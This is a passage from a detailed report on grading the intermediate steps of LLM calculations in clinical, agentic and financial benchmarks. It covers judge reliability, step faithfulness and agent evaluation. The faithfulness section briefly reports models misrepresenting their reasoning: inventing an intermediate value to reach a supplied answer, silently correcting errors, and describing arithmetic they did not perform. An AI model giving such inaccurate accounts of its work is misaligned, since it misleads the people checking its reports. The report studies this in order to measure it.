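If the judge and the expert each passed 90% of formulas, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.44. If they each passed half the formulas, the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

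Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 46 responses passed each stage, so readers can't calculate kappa. Their full pipeline had the right formula in about 93% of cases. If the sample was similar, a judge that passed everything would have scored about as well as theirs.

The correction for chance agreement is often large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

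Kappa has the opposite weakness when errors are rare. If both graders pass 98% of steps and agree on 97%, kappa is only 0.23. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) instead recommends averaging the share of right answers that the judge passes and the share of wrong answers that it catches. A judge that passes everything scores 50% by this measure, however rare the errors are.

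These two rates also make it possible to correct a pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90% of right answers and catches 70% of wrong ones. If a model's true pass rate is θ, the judge will report on average

0.9 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ)

A model that is right 40% of the time would appear to score 54%, and one that is right 90% of the time, 84%, so the judge shrinks a 50-point difference to 30. An evaluator who knows both rates can solve the equation for θ.

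False rejections are a particular problem for stage grading because a response has to pass every stage. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct steps, independently at each of four stages, it will fail about 19% of flawless responses. GPT-4o's outcome score was 62.7%. Even if every response that earned that score had been flawless, such a judge would have lowered the score by about 12 points, to 51%. That is more than half of the reported 19-point drop. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the judge wrongly failed correct steps, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from false rejections.

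### Changing the judge

Wang and colleagues used three judges to grade arithmetic. When the pipeline had no code, the judges gave different figures for the share of failures that began with arithmetic. The table also shows their figures for the version with code.

| Judge | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 3.2% |

A developer who used GPT-4.1 as the judge might decide that arithmetic hardly matters, while one who used DeepSeek-R1 would probably add a calculator. But all three judges' grades show that code reduces arithmetic errors, so comparing two systems under the same judge is safer than relying on an absolute figure from any one judge.

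*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that accuracy alone can't explain why a score moves when the judge changes. The new judge may be more capable or differently biased, or the program that reads its verdicts may handle them differently. A newer model isn't reliably a better judge, either. Across four sets of judging tasks, no MiniMax model showed a statistically significant improvement over the one before it. The best judge also varied by task, so a judge's record on chatbot answers is weak evidence of how well it grades formulas.

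### Leniency when the ending looks right

Stage grading is meant to find errors hidden by a correct final answer, but these may be the errors an LLM judge is most likely to excuse. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this tendency among the known biases of LLM judges and calls it "fallacy oversight".

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 answers from high-school mathematics exams. No model matched the expert's score on more than 38% of the answers, while a second human grader matched it on 82% of a sample of 50.

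In one case, a student finding the area of a triangle wrote that all three sides were 3 "by the Law of Cosines", without showing the algebra, and got the right area. The expert gave 9 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro gave all 14, on the grounds that the phrase implied the missing step. A judge of clinical calculations could similarly credit a model with a unit conversion it didn't show because its final answer was right.

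In another case, a student made a mistake in the first simplification. Gemini identified it but still credited later steps that followed correctly from the wrong function, giving 11 marks where the expert gave 2. This is partly a disagreement about follow-through marks, and an evaluator who wants to award them might agree with Gemini's marks on some of those steps.

The judges did better on solutions written by language models. Gemini matched the expert on 68% of these, compared with 38% of the students' answers, so the exam results probably overstate the problem for stage grading. But Gemini was off by at least two marks on 13% of the model-written solutions. Telling it to verify the work before scoring didn't help, and raised the share of errors this large on the students' answers from 29% to 35%.

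A better remedy may be to show the formula judge only the formula and the reference, so that a correct final answer can't influence it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often reject a faulty inference when they see it in isolation, even though they made the same inference in their own proof. The study didn't test judges, but the result is another reason to show a judge one step at a time.

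### Validating a judge

An evaluator needs to know how often the judge catches errors at each stage and how often it rejects correct work. Ordinary samples contain too few errors to measure how often the judge catches them. If 5% of responses have an arithmetic error, experts would have to grade about 1,000 responses to find 50.

Planting errors in correct responses, one stage at a time, takes less work. The evaluator should also make harmless changes, which the judge ought to accept. The table gives examples for the 55-year-old man whose creatinine clearance is 24.0 mL/min.

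| Stage | Planted error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Multiply by 0.85, the factor for women | Rearrange the equation |
| Values | Record his weight as 86 kg instead of 96 | Add his height, which the equation doesn't use |
| Conversion | Use 417 µmol/L as if it were mg/dL | Round the converted creatinine from 4.72 to 4.7 |
| Arithmetic | Work out 72 × 4.72 as 349.84 | Combine two lines of working |
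| Final answer | Report 42.0 after calculating 24.0 | Report 24 instead of 24.0 |

Each planted error in the first four stages should come in two versions, one where the error leads to a wrong answer and one where the response still ends with the correct 24.0. If the judge catches fewer errors in the second version, it is being lenient because the final answer looks right. Using the wrong sodium equation for a patient with a glucose of 300 is a natural test of this kind.

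Fifty planted errors per stage are enough for a useful check of the judge. If it catches all 50, its true miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 6%.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the evaluator also needs a sample of real responses. The sample should cover every calculator and include both right and wrong final answers, as well as both code and written working if the models produce both. Two experts should grade it separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then resolve any disagreements.

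The evaluator should publish the counts for each stage: right steps passed, right steps failed, wrong steps passed and wrong steps failed. Readers can then calculate kappa and both rates. An overall figure can hide a weak stage. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) studied chatbot replies to people with signs of psychosis. Three judges had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

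**Using several judges.** A second judge helps mainly because its disagreements with the first show which cases a person should check. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that taking a majority of five votes from one small model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models from different developers also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across developers. As with reference answers, the experts should therefore also review a random sample of the cases where the judges agree.

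The evaluator should also keep every raw verdict and record how the program handled any it couldn't read. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for the first answer. They hadn't recorded how often this happened, so they couldn't tell whether the gains came from discussion between the judges.

Checking steps with a program, where possible, avoids most of these problems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models write proofs in a very simple formal language, so that a program could overlook small slips in notation and find the first real error without a judge. Arithmetic, unit conversion and most equations are formal enough to check the same way. Experts should spend most of their time on steps that are not, such as deciding whether "trace ascites" counts as fluid in the abdomen.

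### Whether the working produced the answer

Even a perfect judge can grade only what the model wrote. Researchers call written working faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that the working be enough to determine the answer and that the model have used it.

Models can break both conditions on simple arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features worked like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60, and others did part of the addition. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

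Other cases matter more for stage grading. In an example of silent correction, a model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. A judge would rightly mark the first step wrong, although the error didn't affect the answer. In another case, a model was told that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, and it worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer. Similarly, if a patient's note already states the score, the model could copy the total and then choose criteria that add up to it, and all four grades might be "correct".

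In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice medical questions. They changed a clinical detail, for example from acute to chronic mountain sickness, and had the model answer again. For the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these changes neither affected the answer nor appeared in the reasoning. Corrupting the written reasoning also left accuracy almost unchanged.

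Clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so the unchanged answers aren't evidence of a fault by themselves. The failure to mention the new detail is more worrying. Xu and colleagues left the question in place when they corrupted the reasoning, so a model could have solved it again.

A related test removes one step at a time. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a version in which researchers replace each step with "redacted" and rerun the model. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of steps changed the answer in a test of this kind. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time across 486 medical questions. These tests can understate how much a model relies on its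 working, because the model may reconstruct a missing step from the others.

### Why calculations may differ

Most of this medical evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer from memory, whereas it usually has to calculate a new patient's creatinine clearance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task.

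*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small programs to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On questions that mainly required recall, the programs could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer well before its written reasoning revealed it. On hard science questions, the prediction and the written reasoning improved at about the same rate. This difference between question types was smaller for a second model, GPT-OSS.

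Wang and colleagues' results suggest that clinical equations are closer to the hard questions. GPT-4o got 14% of them right when it gave only an answer and 44% when it wrote out its working, even though the second figure counts only responses with every stage correct. On point scores, its accuracy rose from 24% to 43%. Writing out the working clearly helped, but these results don't show that every line of it contributed. Point scores are easier to guess, so the list of criteria is more likely to be a justification written after the model had settled on a score.

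The last steps of a model's written reasoning may have the least effect on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model's answer is often fixed well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. An error in one of those later steps still deserves a failing grade, but it probably didn't affect the answer.

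Calculations allow a more precise test than multiple-choice questions because the evaluator can predict the new answer. Suppose a model has written that the 55-year-old man weighs 96 kg. The evaluator changes this to 86 kg, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the answer becomes 21.5, the later steps used the written weight. If it stays at 24.0, the model may have ignored its own working or taken the weight from the note again. Removing the note before the model continues would help distinguish these explanations.

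### Hidden and summarised reasoning

For many commercial models, the evaluator can't run this test because developers hide the full reasoning and often show only a short summary. A summary can leave out a value, or a slip that the model later corrected, so a step missing from the summary isn't evidence that the model skipped it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) examined 18 hidden traces from one Claude model, and in half of them the answer came before its derivation.

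A fixed schema has the same limitation. When a model reasons privately and then fills in fields for the formula, values and arithmetic, it is reporting a calculation it may already have finished. The evaluator should grade those fields and describe the result as a grade of the report.

Such a grade is still useful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from valid reasoning, and stage grades measure only validity. A doctor who reads that a model used a creatinine of 4.72 mg/dL can check that value against the laboratory result, regardless of how the model reached its answer. A wrong equation in the model's report could mislead the reader.

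A "correct" formula grade doesn't prove that the model used that formula to calculate its answer. A developer who wants to know what to fix still needs to test the diagnosis by giving the model the piece it seems to have gotten wrong, such as the formula or an extracted value, and checking whether its answer is then correct.

### Code and tool logs

Executed code is firmer evidence because the program actually produces the number. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly argues that systems that translate a problem into symbols for a solver avoid the faithfulness problem for structured tasks, but that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning.

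The evaluator still needs to check that the model's final answer matches the program's output, since models sometimes submit a different number. The evaluator also needs to rerun the program with a different weight or creatinine value, because a program that prints 24.0 for any input only records an answer the model reached some other way. Comments in the code should be treated as cautiously as any other written explanation.

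A tool log can do the same for the extracted values. If the system around the model records each call to a calculator, the log contains the exact weight, creatinine and units that went into the result. The evaluator can grade those values instead of the ones the model later reports. The log must come from the system, because a model can write a convincing account of a call it never made.

Neither kind of record shows why the model chose its inputs. If a log contains "hypertension: false" for a patient with well-controlled hypertension, the model could have missed the diagnosis, misunderstood the criterion or guessed. To tell these apart, the evaluator can change the sentence about hypertension in the patient's note, for example to "no history of hypertension" or "uncontrolled hypertension", and see whether the input changes.

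## Agents that choose the calculator and fetch the data

A doctor considering a blood thinner for a patient may simply ask how likely the patient is to have a stroke or a serious bleed. A model that acts as an agent, working in several steps with outside tools, must recognise that the question calls for two scores, CHA₂DS₂-VASc and HAS-BLED. It must then find the patient's details in the hospital's records and calculate both.

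Formula selection therefore becomes a real choice, where most earlier tests asked only for recall. The evaluator also needs extra reference material:

| Added stage | What the agent does | Reference the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Works out which clinical quantities the doctor wants | A list of those quantities |
| Choosing calculators | Picks one or more that measure them | The acceptable calculators |
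| Querying records | Retrieves the inputs from a database | Each value and where it is stored |
| Passing results on | Uses one calculator's result as another's input | The dependencies and each intermediate result |

Two benchmarks from 2026 grade most of these stages. Neither separately grades whether the agent read the request correctly, so a misread request looks like a wrong choice of calculator.

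### MedMCP-Calc

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 clinical scenarios. GPT-5 drafted a workflow for each scenario, usually with four to ten calculators, and rewrote it as a doctor's request that named no calculators. People then reviewed the results. The agent could query a simulated database of patient records, search the web and run Python. Its nine tables held records for 49,419 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised hospital records, plus invented records for the test patients.

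The three main measures are averages over the tasks:

- **Calculator selection:** the share of the required calculators that the agent chose.
- **Evidence acquisition:** the share of the required data items that it retrieved.
- **Numerical accuracy:** the share of the required calculators for which it gave the right number.

Zhu and colleagues' formula for numerical accuracy divides by the number of calculators required, but their written definition divides by the number the agent used. Under the written definition, an agent could score 100% on a ten-calculator task by getting one easy calculation right and attempting no others. They probably used the formula, because no model's numerical accuracy exceeds its selection score. If so, dividing a model's numerical accuracy by its selection score gives the share of correctly chosen calculators that produced the right number.

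| Model | Selection | Evidence | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 71% | 34% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 54% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 53% | 27% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 55% | 26% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 52% | 50% | 16% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 41% | 12% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 23% | 3% | 24% |
| CalcMate-30B | 66% | 75% | 20% | 31% |

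Claude Opus 4.5 missed a third of the required calculators and got the wrong number, or none, for about half of the rest. Newer models would probably do better, but grading only the final answer wouldn't show whether the improvement came from choosing calculators or from using them.

Zhu and colleagues trained CalcMate-30B, a small model, to plan the workflow, look up each calculator, query the database and run code. It retrieved more of the evidence than Claude Opus 4.5 but was much less accurate, so having the data did not ensure a correct answer.

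Zhu and colleagues also conclude that models are too reluctant to use tools for arithmetic, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 ran Python 0.06 times per task and reached 27% accuracy, while Llama 3.1 70B ran it 3.41 times per task and reached 1%. Code can't help much if the agent has chosen the wrong calculator or lacks the inputs.

Selection and evidence acquisition don't penalise extras. An agent that chose every calculator and downloaded the patient's whole record would score 100% on both. GPT-5 chose an average of 3.3 calculators per task that weren't in the reference, while most models chose one or two. An F1 score takes extras into account:

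F1 = 2 × correct choices ÷ (calculators required + calculators chosen)

If an agent needs ten calculators and chooses eight, five of them correct, it scores 50% on Zhu and colleagues' measure and has an F1 of 56%. If it also chose ten more wrong calculators, it would still score 50% on their measure, but its F1 would fall to 36%.

### MedCalc-Pro

Zhao and colleagues use F1 to score calculator selection in MedCalc-Pro, which has 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. In 1,048 cases, the question names a single calculator. Another 1,158 cases need several calculators, and 62 are nested, meaning that one calculator takes another's result as input. In the multiple-calculator and nested cases, the question gives only a clinical goal.

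Besides selection, Zhao and colleagues measure whether the agent extracted the required values and whether its final scores were right. For nested cases, they also measure whether it noticed the dependency and got the sub-score right. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in four agent systems. ReAct is a general method in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Each cell gives percentages for single, multiple and nested cases, in that order.

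| System | Selection (F1) | Extraction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent with a medical toolkit | 86 / 29 / 37 | 38 / 15 / 62 | 58 / 16 / 61 |
| MedRaC | 87 / 20 / 0 | 44 / 5 / 0 | 75 / 14 / 0 |
| ReAct | 80 / 54 / 81 | 48 / 35 / 66 | 55 / 38 / 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues' system | 100 / 60 / 87 | 54 / 54 / 88 | 80 / 60 / 76 |

The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that selection remains the main bottleneck when a case needs several calculators, although they conclude that the bottleneck shifts to extraction. Their system scores 60% on selection and 60% on the final result, so most of the loss seems to occur at selection. Missed, wrong and unnecessary calculators also account for 883 of the 1,120 errors they list for these cases (79%). These counts are only a rough guide, because the paper reports examining 50 failed cases, which could hardly contain so many errors.

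Some of the selection errors may also be reasonable choices. Zhao and colleagues built most of the multiple-calculator cases by merging whichever MedCalc-Bench questions were about the same patient. GPT-5.1 then wrote a request to fit those calculators. A doctor might answer the same request with a different score, which would count as an error. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking clinicians to list acceptable alternatives.

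In the single cases, Zhao and colleagues' system has the right values 54% of the time but the right final score 80% of the time. If one wrong value is enough to fail extraction, at least a quarter of the cases have the right score even though a value differs from the reference. Some of these values may not have affected the score. Others may differ because the reference is wrong, since the system was tested on 1,048 cases, the size of the test set before Wang and colleagues removed 108 bad ones.

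### Why MedRaC fell to zero

MedRaC, Wang and colleagues' pipeline, retrieves formulas by their similarity to the question. This works badly when a doctor asks how ill a patient is, because the question's wording may have little in common with the description of the right score.

According to Zhao and colleagues, MedRaC found no valid calculator for any nested case. Without a formula, it had nothing to extract values for and no code to run, so every later measure was also zero for all six models they tried. The zero for extraction therefore doesn't mean the models couldn't read the notes.

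In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a similarity search misses the right calculator. A doctor asks which tools would assess stroke risk, neurological deficits and recovery in a patient with an irregular heartbeat. Their system runs four searches, one with the original question and three with rewritten versions. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the right score for stroke risk, isn't in the top five results of any search. The system still finds it because it merges the searches into a list of 32 candidates and lets the model choose. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the search and gave the model all 77 calculators, it still scored 85% on selection for nested cases.

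Vague wording probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the multiple cases are also vague and MedRaC scored about 20% on selection there. A score of exactly zero with six models suggests a more systematic fault. For example, MedRaC's library may have lacked the calculators for the nested cases, since Zhao and colleagues added 31 calculators to the benchmark. Checking the library for every required calculator would show whether any were missing.

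### How an error spreads through a nested case

One of Zhu and colleagues' scenarios concerns a 58-year-old man in intensive care with pneumonia and failing lungs. The doctor asks how bad the patient's oxygenation is, whether he has acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), and whether to consider ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The reference workflow uses ten calculators. One is the Murray score, which averages four lung-injury ratings, each from 0 to 4. Two of those ratings are based on results from other calculators.

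1. The agent retrieves the blood gas results. The man's arterial oxygen pressure is 68 mmHg while he breathes 80% oxygen.
2. The P/F ratio is the arterial oxygen pressure divided by the fraction of oxygen he breathes: 68 ÷ 0.80 = 85. A ratio below 100 gets 4 points.
3. Lung compliance, a measure of how easily the lungs stretch, comes from the ventilator settings. The reference value is 24.4, which gets 3 points.
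4. The chest X-ray and the pressure that the ventilator maintains between breaths supply the other two ratings. The reference Murray score is 3.8, which fits only if both are 4.
5. The Murray score is (4 + 3 + 4 + 4) ÷ 4 = 3.75, or 3.8 after rounding.

The effect of an earlier error depends on whether it moves a result across a threshold:

| Error | Sub-score affected | Murray score |
|---|---|---|
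| None | – | 3.75 |
| Divides by 80 instead of 0.80 | P/F ratio 0.85, still 4 points | 3.75 |
| Records compliance as 42.4 | 2 points instead of 3 | 3.5 |
| Assumes he breathes ordinary air (21% oxygen) | P/F ratio 324, 0 points | 2.75 |

The second row has a badly wrong sub-score but the right final score, so only a separate grade for the sub-score would catch the error. The last row could affect treatment, because doctors often use a Murray score of at least 3 as a criterion for ECMO. The same assumption would also make two other oxygen measures wrong and rule out ARDS. One missing value would make five of the ten calculator results wrong and lower numerical accuracy on this task by 50 points.

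The evaluator can apply follow-through grading to each calculator to avoid counting the error five times. If the agent's P/F ratio is 324, the correct Murray score from its own inputs is 2.75. An agent that reports 2.75 fails on evidence and on the P/F ratio but passes on the Murray calculation.

In this case, GPT-5 actually calculated the P/F ratio correctly but didn't find the ventilator settings, so it couldn't calculate compliance and gave only a partial Murray score. Overall, it chose five of the ten calculators and got two results right. On Zhu and colleagues' measures, it would score 50% for selection and 20% for accuracy.

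Zhao and colleagues' results on nested calculations also show why the sub-score and the final score need separate grades. With ReAct, gpt-oss-120b got 77% of the sub-scores right but only 12% of the final scores, so most failures came after the sub-calculation. With the earlier toolkit agent, the final score was right in about 38 of the 62 cases, compared with 34 for the sub-score, so at least four final scores were right without a correct sub-score.

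### Testing a calculator apart from the agent

*LabFactory* describes a way to check whether a wrong answer from the whole system comes from the calculator itself. Claude Opus 5 built a system with 55 clinical calculators, in which a language model extracts the values and code applies the rules. During construction, one set of tests passed reference values directly to each calculator, as Zhong and colleagues did with their own programs. A second set ran the whole system while varying the wording of the question, the order of the fields and the spelling of the units.

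Together, the two tests narrow down where a fault lies. If a calculator fails on reference values, its code or the reference is wrong. If it passes but the whole system fails, the fault is more likely to be in choosing the calculator, extracting the values or reporting the answer.

On 1,100 notes, an LLM judge accepted 94.45% of the finished system's answers, while an exact text comparison accepted 87.55%, a gap of 76 answers. Some of these may differ from the reference only in format, but lenient judging could explain others, and the records don't identify the judge model. The score may also be too high because the builder could download public data, and the researchers didn't rule out overlap with the test cases. They don't report a separate pass rate for the calculators, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures came from faulty code.

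For nested cases, the evaluator can test each program in the same way. The compliance program should return 24.4 from the reference ventilator settings, and the Murray program should return 3.75 from the reference inputs. The evaluator then connects them. If each program works alone but the combination fails, the fault is in how the value is passed between them. For example, the Murray program might require a rating from 0 to 4 but receive the raw compliance of 24.4.

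### Grading a log of actions

Unlike written working, a log contains every query the agent ran, including failed ones, which the grader should treat differently from errors in a finished solution. In the lung case, GPT-5's first search for blood gas results used the wrong labels and returned only the lactate level. The agent then widened the search and found the rest. The grader should give full credit for that evidence, because the agent had it before needing it, and record the extra query as an inefficiency.

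The order of an agent's actions also matters less than the order of steps in a written solution. One agent may choose all its calculators before opening the database, while another looks at the records first. First-error attribution should therefore follow which steps depend on which, rather than the order in which the agent took them. A wrong Murray score counts as a first error only if all its inputs were right, regardless of when the agent retrieved them.

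A broad query may return hundreds of results, including the right value, and the agent may then enter a different number into the calculator. The evaluator therefore needs to grade separately whether the right value appeared in the query results and whether the agent used it in the calculation.

Many calculations leave no entry in the log. GPT-5 rarely ran Python, so the evaluator had to find most of its results in the text it wrote. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to extract the calculator names, results and database fields from each run, and checked the extraction by repeating it with GPT-5.2 on 20 tasks. The two models agreed on 94% of the names and 92% of the results, but on only 82.5% of the database fields (a kappa of 0.65). Evidence acquisition is therefore the least certain of the three measures. Using a program to match the returned rows directly against the reference values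 would avoid most of the disagreement over field names.

Finally, the evaluator should check that the agent could have found the data. GPT-5 missed the ventilator settings because they were in free-text fields instead of their own columns. It also reported that it couldn't find the patient's oxygen saturation. Zhu and colleagues list that reading under the vital-signs table, but their published layout of the table has no column for it. Storing a working query with each reference value would show whether the agent failed to find the value or the database didn't contain it.

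## Stage grading in finance, physics and statistics

Clinical calculators suit stage grading unusually well because the formula is published, the question usually names it, and the values are in the patient's note. Other fields only partly meet these conditions.

| Field | Formula | Values | Arithmetic | Usual reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | A ratio, growth rate or accounting rule | Figures from company reports and market data | Short sums, often run as code | An expert's answer, with a program or a list of graded steps |
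| Physics | The laws that apply and the equations built from them | The conditions of the problem, often as symbols | Algebra and calculus | A worked solution or a final expression |
| Statistics | A test, a distribution or a model | Counts, sample sizes and estimates | Working out a probability or test statistic | A worked solution |

### FinQA: grading the answer and the program

*FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 8,281 questions that finance professionals wrote about company earnings reports. For each question, the expert wrote a program of up to five steps, drawn from ten operations such as adding, dividing and averaging a table row. The systems under test wrote programs of the same kind and a computer ran them, so wrong answers came from wrong operations or wrong numbers in the program rather than from arithmetic slips.

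Chen and colleagues report both execution accuracy, which is the share of programs that produce the right number, and program accuracy, which is the share that are mathematically equivalent to the expert's program.

One of their examples shows how a wrong program can give the right number. The question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's unvested shares from 2009 to 2010. The table lists 762 shares in 2009 and 713 in 2010, with an average value of $42 in both years. The expert and the system calculated:

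- Expert: (713 × 42 − 762 × 42) ÷ (762 × 42) = −6.43%
- System: (713 − 762) ÷ 762 = −6.43%

The system ignored the value of the shares, which didn't affect the answer because the value hadn't changed. If it had risen to $45, the correct answer would have been +0.25%, but the system would still have given −6.43%.

Chen and colleagues' method of comparing programs can make the opposite mistake and treat two correct programs as different. It replaces each number with a letter, so reordering a sum makes no difference. But suppose a report lists current assets of 40, other assets of 60, total assets of 100 and liabilities of 30. One program calculates net assets as 100 − 30 and another as 40 + 60 − 30. Both are right, but they become *a* − *b* and *c* + *d* − *b*, which do not match.

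The best system scored 61.24% on execution and 58.86% on programs, and human experts scored 91.16% and 87.49%. If every matching program also gave the right number, about 4% of the system's correct answers, and about 4% of the experts', came from programs that didn't match. Experts seldom reach the right number by luck, so many of these programs were probably valid alternatives. The gap between the two scores is therefore a poor estimate of how often a system produces the right number by luck.

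### Scoring the steps of a written solution

Newer models explain their work in sentences, which are harder to compare than programs. *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from 290 templates, each with code that produces the reference steps. The questions contain all the values, so there is little to extract. *FinChain* scores a solution by aligning its steps with the reference steps and comparing both the wording and the intermediate results, which may differ by up to 5%. Step alignment makes up 90% of the combined score and the final answer 10%.

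Final-answer accuracy and the combined score rank models differently. GPT-4.1 had the most correct final answers (84.7%) but a combined score of 65.3, while GPT-5-mini had fewer correct answers (80.3%) and the highest combined score, 67.2. A correct step loses points if its wording differs from the reference, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure how often its working is faulty.

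The 5% tolerance, which Xie and colleagues take from auditing practice, can also let a wrong formula pass. One template asks for the interest on a deposit that compounds quarterly. For $5,000 at 8% for one year, the correct interest is $412.16. A model that compounds once a year gets $400, which is 3% too low and passes. The error is at most about 3.2% across the template's rates of 2% to 8% and terms of one to three years, so the answer would always pass the numerical check.

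### Rubrics for financial research

Other benchmarks use a rubric, a list of criteria each worth points. For *BigFinanceBench*, Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) had finance professionals write 928 research questions with rubrics covering the whole derivation. The best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the points.

One question concerns the education company Udemy, whose business arm has annual recurring revenue of $527.20 million. If existing customers spend 97% as much as they do now and new customers add $25 million, how much will revenue grow in a year? The new revenue, in millions of dollars, is 527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = 536.38, a rise of 1.74%.

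The rubric covers all three stages, with 5 points for the three values, 4 for the two formulas and 21 for the results. (These add up to 30, although the paper gives a total of 32.) But every result must match the reference, so a model that used 95% instead of 97% and did everything else correctly would keep only 6 of the 30 points.

Follow-through grading, which gives credit for a step calculated correctly from an earlier wrong figure, would prevent this. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a system that writes grading rubrics automatically. One of the analysts who compared its rubrics with expert ones noted that neither gave this credit. The analysts also disagreed about how much the inputs should count. For one question, an answer that found only the starting revenues would earn 12.4 points under the automatic rubric and none under the expert's.

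*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave search agents 123 questions and graded three things separately: the facts they retrieved, the sources they used, and the computation and final answer. Facts and computation correspond roughly to extraction and arithmetic. Clinical tests rarely need to grade sources, because the patient's note is the only source.

Wang and colleagues counted how many correct answers also met every evidence criterion. The table shows four of the 15 models on the 118 questions where the answer could be separated from the evidence.

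| Model | Correct answers | Correct with full evidence | Share lacking full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 84 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91 | 82 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78 | 51 | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77 | 68 | 12% |

Across all 15 models, 201 of 1,150 correct answers (17%) lacked full evidence. The last two models in the table would score about equally if only final answers were graded, although one supported far more of its answers. Incomplete evidence is a milder fault than a wrong formula, since an agent may have used the right source and failed to cite it.

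Wang and colleagues also conclude that computation is a bottleneck, because every model scored 5 to 22 points lower on it than on retrieving facts. Their rubrics may produce much of this gap. One question asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a share of American social media advertising, which is 85.278 ÷ 117.70, or 72.45%. An agent that misreads one of Meta's four quarterly figures loses the 30 points for those figures and another 30 for the sum, the division and the answer, even if it calculates perfectly. Computation scores would therefore tend to be lower than retrieval scores even for agents that never made an arithmetic mistake.

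FinDeepIndicator seems to be the closest financial counterpart to the medical scheme. According to Wang and colleagues' *FinFIRST*, it scores the formula, data collection, calculation and answer separately. It covers only financial indicators built from templates, and computing these is much like using a named clinical calculator.

### Why estimates of arithmetic errors differ

Studies in finance attribute anything from 5% to 83% of failures to calculation, largely because they define it differently.

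*FinMMDocR* (2025), a test that includes long documents with charts and tables, counts a mistake as a calculation error only if the model interpreted the question correctly and used the right formula but slipped in the arithmetic. These slips made up 5 of 100 errors. Misreading the documents was the most common problem.

*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E et al., 2025) attributed 80 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 to errors in calculation (32), the formula (21), understanding the question (20) and extraction (7). The model wrote Python code, so ordinary arithmetic slips should have been rare. But the calculation category also covers rounding, unit conversions, percentage formats and signs, and the tolerance is only 0.2%. A calculator wouldn't fix an answer of 0.05 where the expected answer is 5%. The sample also included extra hard questions, so the shares don't describe the benchmark as a whole.

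*FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest share of failures from calculation. A model receives a company's filing in XBRL, a structured format for financial reports, finds a reported total and calculates what the total should be. If a company reports $100 million in cash but the component amounts add up to $95 million, the model should give both numbers. For most models, Wang and colleagues attribute 70–83% of failures to calculation and 10–27% to extraction.

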